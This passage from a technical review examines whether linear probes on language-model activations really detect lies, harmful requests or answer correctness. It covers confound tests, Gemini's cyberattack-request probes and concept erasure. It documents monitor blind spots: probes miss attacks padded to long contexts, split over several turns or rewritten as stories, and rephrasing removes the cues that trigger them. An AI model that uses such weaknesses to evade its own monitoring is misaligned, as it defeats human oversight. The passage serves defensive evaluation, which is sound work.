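| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 / 729 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 / 128 | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 / 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The role-play columns cover the three main role-play directions. With the wording fixed, none of them scored above the band on Llama or Qwen, but one did on Mistral. The knowledge direction scored above the band on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly above it on Qwen. The Gemma result is inconclusive because there were only 34 lies. Only the opening sentence was identical on Gemma. On Llama, an ordinary probe fitted on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.779, not significantly different from the knowledge direction's 0.793. So the wording doesn't explain everything this supervised probe detects on Llama.

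In a second check, the researchers measured how activations differ between denials and claims of knowledge, then removed that component from the knowledge direction. The direction's AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.349 on Llama's whole hazardous-knowledge dataset, but only from 0.793 to 0.792 on the identical replies. Most of the apparent success on the whole dataset therefore depended on wording.

The direction may still not represent the model's knowledge. The lies follow questions the model can answer and the honest denials follow questions it can't, and the two kinds of question could also differ in topic or difficulty. A text classifier could tell the two kinds apart 95% of the time in the question set used to build the direction, and 86% of the time in a second, more closely matched set. The second set gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The direction is therefore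 less likely to be an accident of the first set, but it could still reflect a difference in topic or difficulty that both sets share.

### Reading the same conversation with two models

Comparing two models on identical conversations also controls for the question. Al Zami and colleagues passed the same conversations through Llama and a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. Because the text is the same for both models, a direction that works only in the fine-tuned model must depend on something that the fine-tuning changed.

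The knowledge direction scored 0.861 in the fine-tuned Llama, slightly above the top of the random band (0.824), and 0.629 in the original. But it scored 0.440 in the corresponding version of Mistral.

The comparison also revealed some misleading tests. Other fine-tuned models lie whenever a trigger appears in the conversation. In one of these, the knowledge direction scored 0.943, but it scored 0.937 in the original Llama, which had never learned to lie in response to the trigger. The direction must have been picking up the trigger or something else in the text. Al Zami and colleagues recommend using a fine-tuned liar as a test only if the original model's activations can't already separate the lies from the honest answers.

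### Subtracting the confound

When researchers can't build matched examples, they sometimes remove a confound statistically. They predict the activations from the confound, subtract the prediction and fit a new probe to what remains. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to probes that seemed to detect which kind of reasoning a task required. The paper uses 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks, one each for deduction, induction and inferring the best explanation. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Subtracting the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length reduced accuracy to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

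The result doesn't establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that the probe had detected only format. Each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so the dataset and reasoning labels are perfectly confounded. Subtracting the effect of the dataset amounts to subtracting each dataset's mean activation, which leaves all three classes with practically the same mean. A linear probe would then fall to about chance even if it had been detecting the kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may remove a genuine signal, and they leave a version that subtracts only the effects of option count and response length for future work.

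Two of the study's benchmarks always have four answer options, so comparing them is easier to interpret. A probe could still distinguish them almost perfectly, so it didn't need the number of options and could have used vocabulary, subject or reasoning instead. The researchers also tried to change how the model reasoned by adding the difference between two classes' mean activations, but this worked no better than random directions (p = 0.286). They tried it on at most 15 tasks, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The experiments show that the original 100% isn't evidence of separate kinds of reasoning. Testing whether the model represents them would require deductive and inductive tasks with the same layout and vocabulary.

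*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tests a probe for moral valence on pairs of sentences that share a morally loaded verb, so that only the context makes an act right or wrong. The probe still worked on these pairs, and it transferred to unfamiliar sentence constructions with a score of 0.85. It can't have relied on the verb alone, but it could have used other words in the context.

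### Confounds that nobody has named

Reversed and matched tests cover only the confounds someone has thought of. On Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. Those three tests alone would have suggested that the probe was sound. But it scored 0.171 on the shared-persona data, so von Klinski and colleagues infer that more confounds probably remain to be identified.

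The follow-up question may cause the problem. A model playing a conspiracy theorist might answer "Did you lie?" in character and say that it lied when it called the Moon landing real. A probe that reads the activations at that yes or no would then rank the answers by the persona's view. Nora's private belief in the smaller test wouldn't have this effect, because the model doesn't have to voice her beliefs. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but comparing the model's yes and no replies under the two system prompts would be a simple first step.

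Failing the smaller tests doesn't predict failure on the personas either. Another probe was built from a single question about whether the model is a helpful AI. On Gemma 4, it scored 0.257 on likelihood and 0.001 on persona belief, but 0.916 on the shared-persona data.

A text classifier can help researchers find confounds they hadn't suspected. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier that used only which words appeared in a prompt predicted the labels of 400 test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. With shuffled labels it averaged 0.515, and prompt length alone gave 0.595. The most informative words included "choice", "would" and "say" for one label and "write" and "message" for the other, which suggests that the two classes contained different kinds of task. Researchers could then match the classes on kind of task and test the probe again.

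The classifier shows only that a confound is available, not that the probe uses it. It also can't find confounds that don't show up in the text. For example, two models reading the same text may differ in how firmly they have adopted a role.

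## Probes that monitor requests and answers in use

When a probe monitors a deployed model, nobody controls which correlations change. Users paste in long documents, hold conversations over many turns and phrase things in ways the training data didn't include, often all at once. Tests under such shifts measure how much performance a probe loses but seldom identify the cause, because they don't isolate one property as the reversed and matched test sets do.

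### Probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they add almost nothing to the cost of serving a model, which computes the activations anyway. Having a second language model check every request can double that cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. The researchers put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

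They fitted the probes on activations from the middle of the network for about 3,200 prompts. Nearly all the prompts were short, because activations from long prompts take up too much memory. They then tested the probes on coding requests from a different Google product, conversations over several turns, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and prompts padded with code to nearly a million tokens. They set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The last column of the table combines the errors from all the tests using these weights. All figures are percentages.

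| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 6.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe, also fitted on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 2.4 |
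| Attention within short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 2.0 |

### Why long prompts broke the probes

The first probe in the table scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10, and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request averages 10 on its own. If it appears among 900,000 tokens of code, the average for the whole text is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. Harmful requests had high averages in the short training prompts because the request made up most of the text.

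The first probe probably failed mainly because of how it combined the tokens, so a better direction would hardly have helped. The second probe fits its weights in the same way, but scores a prompt by the highest value of a moving average in which each new token counts for half. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks.

Taking the highest value across positions causes false alarms instead. If each position independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a harmless 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The second probe flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

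An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it isn't linear, and then computes a weighted average of the token scores v:

score = (e^(s₁)v₁ + e^(s₂)v₂ + …) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

where s is the relevance it assigns to each token. Dilution affects this average too. Even if each request token has 1,000 times the weight of a code token, 100 of them among 900,000 get only 10% of the total weight.

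Kramár and colleagues found two remedies. Training the attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. Computing the attention average within every window of ten tokens and taking the highest result cut the share to 3% without any long training prompts. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, also produced designs that take a maximum over tokens. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks, but the search had used some long prompts as feedback, so this isn't a clean test of generalization from short prompts.

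No design was best on every test. The windowed probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21% of these, respectively. The researchers conclude that probes need both a suitable architecture and varied training data to generalize broadly, and that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

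The linear probes might have done better with more suitable training settings. On 12 public datasets, a linear probe fitted with the same software had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. The researchers blame the gap on settings they had tuned for larger probes. But poor fitting can't explain the failure on long prompts, because the ordinary attention probe failed there too.

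### What the combined error concealed

The ordinary attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model, missed 55%. Yet the probe's weighted error was slightly lower (3.5% versus 3.7%). Under an earlier weighting, in which missed attacks counted a fifth as much, the probe ranked third out of 15 classifiers despite missing 92% of long attacks. As with average accuracy on Waterbirds, a classifier can have a good overall score and still fail on most examples of one kind.

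Validation data couldn't reveal the problem either, because they contained no long prompts. Kramár and colleagues fitted each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For the ordinary attention probe, the one they kept had a weighted test error of 3.5%, while the lowest test error among the 100 was 1.8%. They could have identified that more robust probe only from the test results.

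### Malicious prompts and the way people phrase them

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes for malicious prompts in general on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted each probe on one dataset of malicious prompts and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from those datasets, but detected only 0 to 43% of malicious prompts from two other datasets. They still correctly classified 79 to 95% of prompts from a new source of harmless prompts.

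A general drop in scores that left the ranking intact cannot explain all of these figures. One probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged 10% of the new harmless prompts, but only 1.2% of the malicious prompts in one dataset and none in the other. If the probe had still ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones, it would have flagged at least as large a share of the malicious prompts, whatever the threshold.

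To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The probes flagged 63 to 92% of the resulting prompts as malicious. After GPT-4o rephrased these prompts, the probes flagged 0 to 17% of them. So the phrasing typical of malicious datasets often set off the probes by itself. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about killing a computer process.

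Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The evidence supports well the claim that the probes learned these patterns and words, but it doesn't show that harmfulness had no influence on the score. The rewriting experiment tested only three of the four combinations of content and phrasing, leaving out harmful content with the typical phrasing removed. The substitutions may also have been imperfect, because the researchers asked for replacement words that sounded or looked like the originals, and some of the new sentences are odd.

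A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on held-out prompts. Surface cues were therefore enough for high accuracy in these datasets, though this doesn't prove that the probes used them. The choice of layer made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models detected 23 to 46% of the malicious prompts in one of the unfamiliar datasets.

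The composition of the training data probably explains much of this. General instruction datasets contain few harmless prompts that resemble malicious ones, so the probes' training data had hardly any conflicting examples. For the Gemini training data, experts collected harmless security questions to serve as such examples. On new questions of this kind, the windowed probe had a false alarm rate of 6.7% and the averaging linear probe 11.4%. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but the results match what the theory of conflicting examples predicts.

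Training on several datasets may also help. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies attacks hidden in prompts and reports that probes on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.912 on datasets left out of training. This is well below a perfect score of 1, but much better than the near-total failures that Wang and colleagues found with one malicious dataset.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

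Probes can also estimate whether a model's own answer is correct. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, researchers fitted more than 2,000 such probes, each on 1,800 examples, under five degrees of shift. They scored each probe on how well it orders answers for rejection. Discarding the answers it rates lowest for reliability first should raise the average quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the best possible order, 0 a random one, and a negative score one that is worse than random.

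The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets with answers of about two words and three with answers of about 37 words. The probe is a small neural network that reads the middle layer.

| Fitted on | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
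| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No fitting: probability of the answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

The last row uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer. On short answers, this simple measure beat the probe under every shift.

Small differences between the rows may be noise, because when the task changed, scores on a single dataset varied between random starting points with a standard deviation of 0.10. For both lengths, the drop from the first row to the others is much larger than this. In a reduced version of the evaluation, four times as much training data raised the different-task score only from 0.30 to 0.32.

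Some design choices mattered only under distribution shift. Across Llama and Gemma, a probe that read the answer's last token scored an average of 0.57 on familiar data, and one that averaged over the answer's tokens scored 0.58. On a different task, their average scores were 0.09 and 0.25. Held-out performance on familiar data would have given almost no reason to choose the second probe.

The linear probe's different-task score also depended on how the probe was fitted. Gradient descent gave 0.26, about the same as the neural network's score. Exact least squares gave 0.05, and adding a ridge penalty raised this to 0.11. These results are consistent with the weight formula from the first section. Exact least squares was also worse on familiar data (0.39 against 0.52), so ordinary overfitting accounts for part of the gap.

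### A signal that remains but changes its relation to the label

Probes fitted and tested within each dataset still worked, which suggests that the relation between activations and correctness differs across datasets. The researchers also found this difference when they reduced the activations to the two linear combinations that best predicted answer quality and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality. Combinations fitted on PubmedQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, gave a correlation of 0.35 on held-out answers from that dataset. Combinations fitted on nine other datasets gave a correlation of 0.62 on their training data but −0.07 on PubmedQA.

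This doesn't show what changed. The researchers acknowledge that a new task usually brings a different domain, answer length and level of difficulty, and that they can't separate these factors. Holding answer length fixed while changing the task, for example, would show whether length matters by itself.

On long answers, the quality measure also contributes to the low scores. The main results use AlignScore, a model that rates whether an answer agrees with a reference. When GPT-5 graded the answers instead, for both fitting and testing, the PubmedQA scores rose from 0.39 to 0.69 on familiar data, from 0.04 to 0.31 with nine other datasets, and from 0.19 to 0.46 with a different task. Probes for long answers still lose a lot under shift, but the near-total failure in the table is partly due to the AlignScore labels. For example, AlignScore gave low ratings to PubmedQA answers that were just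 yes or no, and a probe could learn to predict those ratings from the format.

Changing how the probe represents its input may help. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that use anchors, a set of reference examples from the original dataset, to make activations comparable. When probes trained on one set of maths problems were applied to another, the AUROC was 0.753 with anchors and 0.630 without. For probes that detect unsafe content, anchors made almost no difference on average (0.779 against 0.783).

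### A fragile probe against the alternatives

For short answers, the model's own probability is a better choice than a probe whenever the data may shift. It takes as little compute as a probe and needs no labels. A probe is slightly better on familiar data. For long answers, the probe may be the only useful option of the two, provided the labels are reliable.

The main alternative to probes for detecting malicious prompts is to ask a language model. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on four datasets, including the two where the probes had failed. But this requires running a model again on every prompt, and probes are meant to avoid that extra computation.

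If one short prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million short prompts would contain 100 attacks. At the error rates in the Gemini results, the windowed probe and Flash would each catch about 91 of them, but the probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms and Flash about 3,000. Neither is precise enough to justify blocking users on its output alone, but the probe takes far less compute to run as a first filter.

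Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a cascade. The system passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends only the rest to Flash. The version with the lowest error sent about 8% of prompts to Flash (one passage of the paper gives 3%) and did better than either classifier alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, presumably because it sends Flash fewer prompts. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

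A cascade can correct the probe only where the probe is uncertain. The averaging linear probe gives a long attack almost the same score as harmless code, so most such attacks would fall below the lower threshold and never reach Flash. A method from *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* instead relies more on the model's own probability the further an example's activations lie from the training data. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 under the larger shifts, where it had effectively stopped using the probe. On long answers, where the model's probability is no better than chance, it scored worse than the probe on familiar data (0.20 against 0.32) and close to chance elsewhere.

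## Checks that go beyond held-out accuracy

Testing a probe on shifted data is the most direct way to find out whether it is fragile, but this requires labelled examples from settings that developers may not have foreseen. Other checks need only the original data, the probe's direction or the model itself. Most of them are meant to test for something else, such as whether a probe has memorised its training data or whether a model uses a concept, so a probe can pass many of them and still depend on a confound.

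### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They studied part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and fitted an identical probe to the random tags. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe can do well only by recognising each word from its activations and memorising its tag. They then define

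selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from the early language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have memorised most of the tags. Restricting the linear probe's weights to a matrix of rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 points and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.2 points.

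High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a confound. Random labels are unrelated to any confound as well as to the target, so a probe that reads only a confound does badly on them and gets high selectivity. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the representation encodes the target, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as a sign of this.

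The method adds even less for probes on whole statements. If every statement is different and has its own random label, no probe can predict the held-out labels, so control accuracy is 50% and selectivity is just held-out accuracy minus 50 points.

Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. Activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its random tag.

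A control can test for a confound if it preserves the confound's relation to the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how success varies with position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes. The real probes therefore used information besides position, though they may have used position too.

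### Classifiers on surface text

A surface baseline is a classifier that uses only the text, such as which words it contains, or only the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before the model processes its context. If the baseline does no better than chance, the probe's accuracy can't come from cues the baseline can use. In practice, surface baselines often do very well, as the word-count classifiers for malicious prompts did.

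Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network and fitted a linear probe to the output. It tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer. Words were therefore harder to identify from the second layer, and the probe there probably relied less on word identity. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had added almost nothing to that layer.

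When a surface classifier sets a strong baseline, researchers can score the probe separately on the examples that classifier gets wrong. In these examples, the cues the classifier learned conflict with the label, even if nobody has identified those cues. Some of the examples may be mislabeled, so someone should read a sample before drawing conclusions.

### Regressing out a measured confound

Researchers who have measured a confound can regress it out of the activations, as Sahoo and colleagues did, and fit a new probe to the residuals. For a confound with two values, this means subtracting each confound group's mean activation from the activations in that group. If the new probe still works, its accuracy can't come from the difference between those means.

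A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the regression removes variance even from a feature that responds only to the target. If the target and the confound have correlation r, the regression removes a share r² of the target's variance from such a feature. That share is 81% at r = 0.9. At r = 1 nothing remains, as with Sahoo and colleagues' dataset labels.

The fitted direction may be good even if accuracy on the residuals is poor. Fitting least squares to the residuals gives the activations the same weights as fitting to the original activations with the confound's label as an extra input, which lets the label account for whatever it can. Researchers can apply those weights to the original activations, preferably on data with balanced groups. Scoring residuals also requires the confound's label for every new example, a drawback that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues,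 2026) points out.

Balancing the groups doesn't change the activations, so it keeps all the variation due to the target. But it leaves less data, and like regression, it can't help when the target and confound always agree.

### The angle between two probes

Another approach is to fit one probe for the target and another for the confound, and compare their directions. Singh (2026) did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, using two language models with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify sentiment on data with a planted shortcut. In one version of the data, negative texts were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive texts began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The measure is the absolute cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which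 is 0 when they are at right angles. The table gives results with the shortcut in 99% of the training examples. The accuracy gap is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on texts with the shortcut minus its accuracy on texts without it.

| Shortcut | Model | Cosine | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.28 | 30.2 points |
| Capital letters | Gemma 3 1B | 0.23 | 37.4 points |
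| Speaker prefix | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.007 | 14.0 points |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma 3 1B | 0.009 | 11.5 points |

A cosine near zero doesn't rule out reliance on a confound. Singh treats the prefix as a shortcut that the models represent but that does little harm, because its direction is nearly at right angles to sentiment. But the prefix's 14-point gap on Llama is almost as large as the 15-point gap for a third shortcut, word overlap between two sentences, which Singh counts as harmful. The cosine may also be unstable, since in a run with less training data the prefix's cosine on Llama was between about 0.09 and 0.15, much like that for word overlap.

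Singh also penalized this kind of alignment during training. The penalty raised accuracy in the absence of the shortcut when the shortcut was capitals or word overlap, but not when it was the prefix. The improvement was exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, and this coincidence is a reason to replicate the result independently.

All these gaps come from fine-tuned models, so they are only indirect evidence about probes on a frozen model. The covariance-weighted cosine is the better measure for a probe, for the same reason as in comparisons between truth probes.

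### Plain and whitened directions

Another comparison needs no label for the confound. Researchers compute the difference-of-means direction twice, once on the original activations and once after whitening them, and measure the angle between the two directions. A large angle means that variation within the classes strongly affects the direction.

An unreviewed forum post from June 2026 tried a simple version of this, which deletes only the direction of largest variance within the classes. For refusal, the cosine between the original direction and the second one, found after the deletion, was 0.12 in Mistral, 0.54 in Gemma 2 and at least 0.92 in Llama 3. The post interprets a low cosine as a sign of a confound and recommends using the second direction when the cosine is below 0.80. In Gemma 2, removing the original direction from the activations raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points,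 while removing the second one lowered it by 17. That suggests the second direction was closer to what the model uses. But the threshold was chosen and evaluated on the same 22 cases. The post also claims a detection AUROC of at least 0.91 throughout but lists 0.49 for one direction in Mistral.

Following the recommendation can also lead to the wrong direction. In the two-feature example with a noisy core feature, the difference of means is (1, 0.9). Within each class, the core feature has variance 1 and the confound has variance 0.23, so the method deletes the core feature and keeps only the confound. The cosine is 0.67, so applying the post's rule would mean using the confound. In the suppressor example, the cosine is 0.71 although there is no confound. A low cosine is a reason to test both directions on new data, but it isn't enough to determine which is better.

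### Probes fitted to another probe's mistakes

The deliberately misaligned probes in *Probing the Probes* come from the mistakes of ordinary ones. The experiments used the image network ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses. For each object, the researchers

1. fitted an ordinary probe to 50 images with the object and 50 without it,
2. ran this probe on other images without the object and collected 50 that it flagged by mistake,
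3. fitted a second probe to separate these false positives from images that it had as ordinary negatives.

Although the second probe was trained only on images without the object, it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". The researchers cite these results as evidence that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations.

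However, a probe with no confound could give a similar result. Suppose a probe uses only a noisy core feature. Its false positives are images without the object in which noise raised that feature. A second probe trained to recognise these images would learn to use the same feature, so it would also detect the object. Choosing the images by their scores on the first probe also makes the two probes' directions similar. The experiment shows that a probe trained without any positive examples can reach 74% accuracy, but it doesn't establish how much the ordinary probe relies on a confound.

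The paper's other tests are more informative about this. It measures what it calls hard accuracy by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, which is a form of matched test.

| Probe | Ordinary test images | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Fitted to the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The probe fitted to outlines had to respond where the object was in the image. It was the least accurate on ordinary images and the most accurate on random backgrounds, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have discarded it. The other probes' accuracy may have dropped on random backgrounds partly because the network represents objects less well in unnatural composite images. Refitting the probes on such images would show how much of the drop this explains.

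The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to a probe's output that lie within the object's outline. It was 0.161 for logistic regression and 0.231 for the probe fitted to outlines. The share depends on the size of the object, so it is more useful for comparing probes than as an absolute figure.

The last test changes something that should be irrelevant to the concept, for example by flipping the image, and measures the resulting change in activations, Δz. For a direction v of length 1, augmentation robustness is the average of

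1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Logistic regression scored 0.989 for flipped images and 0.938 for random backgrounds. Both scores are lower than the score of about 0.997 that a random direction would get. The activations have about 100,000 coordinates, and a random direction in a space that large is nearly at right angles to any given change. The probe's direction was therefore much more aligned with changes of background than a random one would be.

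For language models, the researchers suggest changing the spelling, capitalisation or language of the text. They warn that this kind of test loses its value if people train the probe on the same changes.

### Steering and projection

Interventions test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Projection removes the component along the direction:

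a′ = a − (w · a)w / ‖w‖²

If steering along the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour and steering with a random vector of equal length doesn't, something along that direction can influence the output. It may not be the feature the probe was meant to detect, as with Marks and Tegmark's direction separating likely from unlikely text.

Projecting a direction out is a stricter test than steering along it, since a model may respond to steering along a direction that it doesn't normally use. In the forum post, a logistic regression direction for sycophancy in Llama 3 could detect and steer the behaviour, but projecting it out had no measurable effect. The lack of an effect isn't conclusive either, because later layers may restore what the projection removed, or the model may have other copies of the feature.

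Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which extends projection to whole concepts. Almost any damage to a network makes it perform worse, so researchers compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. This comparison can rule out general damage as the explanation, but not damage to a particular feature that correlates with the concept.

### Why removal inherits the probe's fault

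Amnesic probing originally used iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeatedly fits a probe and projects out its direction. Kumar and colleagues analyze INLP in their Theorem 3.2, which assumes the conditions of their lemma. Under those conditions, a probe for a concept also gives weight to main-task features.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, zₘ for a person's profession and zₚ for gender. The main task is to predict the profession, and the classifier for it reads only zₘ. The probe for gender has the direction (wₘ, wₚ), scaled to length 1. After one projection, the profession coordinate is

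zₘ′ = (1 − wₘ²)zₘ − wₘwₚzₚ

A clean gender probe has wₘ = 0, so projecting out its direction leaves the profession coordinate zₘ unchanged. If the probe's direction is (wₘ, wₚ) = (0.6, 0.8), the projection changes zₘ to 0.64zₘ − 0.48zₚ, where zₚ is the gender coordinate. Two people with the same profession (zₘ = 1) and gender values of 2 and −2 then have profession coordinates of −0.32 and 1.6. A classifier that didn't depend on gender before the projection now gives them different answers.

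The theorem covers three kinds of damage:

- If the probe has weight on both kinds of feature, the first projection mixes them, and later projections can't undo this.
- If it has weight only on the main-task features, the first projection damages those and leaves the concept untouched.
- Every further projection along a new direction shrinks the activations, as long as they still have some component along it. Enough rounds can therefore destroy all the information, in this example after two.

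This explains the results of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, in which removing a concept damaged classifiers that had never used it, and amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion. Steering and projecting out a single direction have the same weakness, because they also take their direction from the probe. Suppose a truth probe partly detects how probable the wording is, and the model uses that probability to choose its answers. Projecting out the probe's direction can then change the answers whether or not the model uses truth.

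Kumar and colleagues propose testing any method for removing a concept on a classifier known not to use that concept. A method that makes this classifier depend on the concept is unsuitable. This is a good test, but researchers can build such a classifier more easily for a planted concept than for deception.

### What LEACE guarantees

Least-squares concept erasure, introduced in *LEACE* (2023), avoids the repeated fitting of probes. It calculates what to remove directly from the covariance between the activations and the concept. The calculation whitens the activations, projects out the directions that covary with the concept, and then reverses the whitening:

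x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation, W the whitening matrix, W⁺ its (pseudo)inverse and P the projection onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening. For a yes/no concept, this removes a single direction.

The paper proves that three conditions are equivalent: the activations have the same mean in every class of the concept, they have zero covariance with the concept, and no linear predictor has a lower average loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as that of logistic regression. LEACE edits the activations so that they meet these conditions on the data used to fit it. It changes the activations less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear method that meets the conditions.

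LEACE is more precise than INLP. To remove 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the categories better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, which would suggest that BERT mainly uses parts of speech there, but LEACE damaged them most at layer 11 and only mildly before layer 8.

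The researchers also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. For LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss in bits per byte was 0.69 both before any removal and after removing random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that doesn't correct for correlations between features. Someone using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

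The guarantee has several limits:

- A nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept.
- The guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser, and new data may differ by chance or because correlations have changed.
- Equal averages over the whole population don't imply equal averages within each class of some other label.

When a confound correlates with the target, a score that depends only on the target has a higher average in the confound group with the larger share of positive examples. Erasing the confound with LEACE makes the two groups' averages equal for every linear score, so a linear score that still predicts the target must offset the original difference, for example by depending negatively on the confound. He et al. prove that when two yes/no labels are associated, no transformation can keep a linear signal for one while removing the other's from both the whole population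 and each class of the first.

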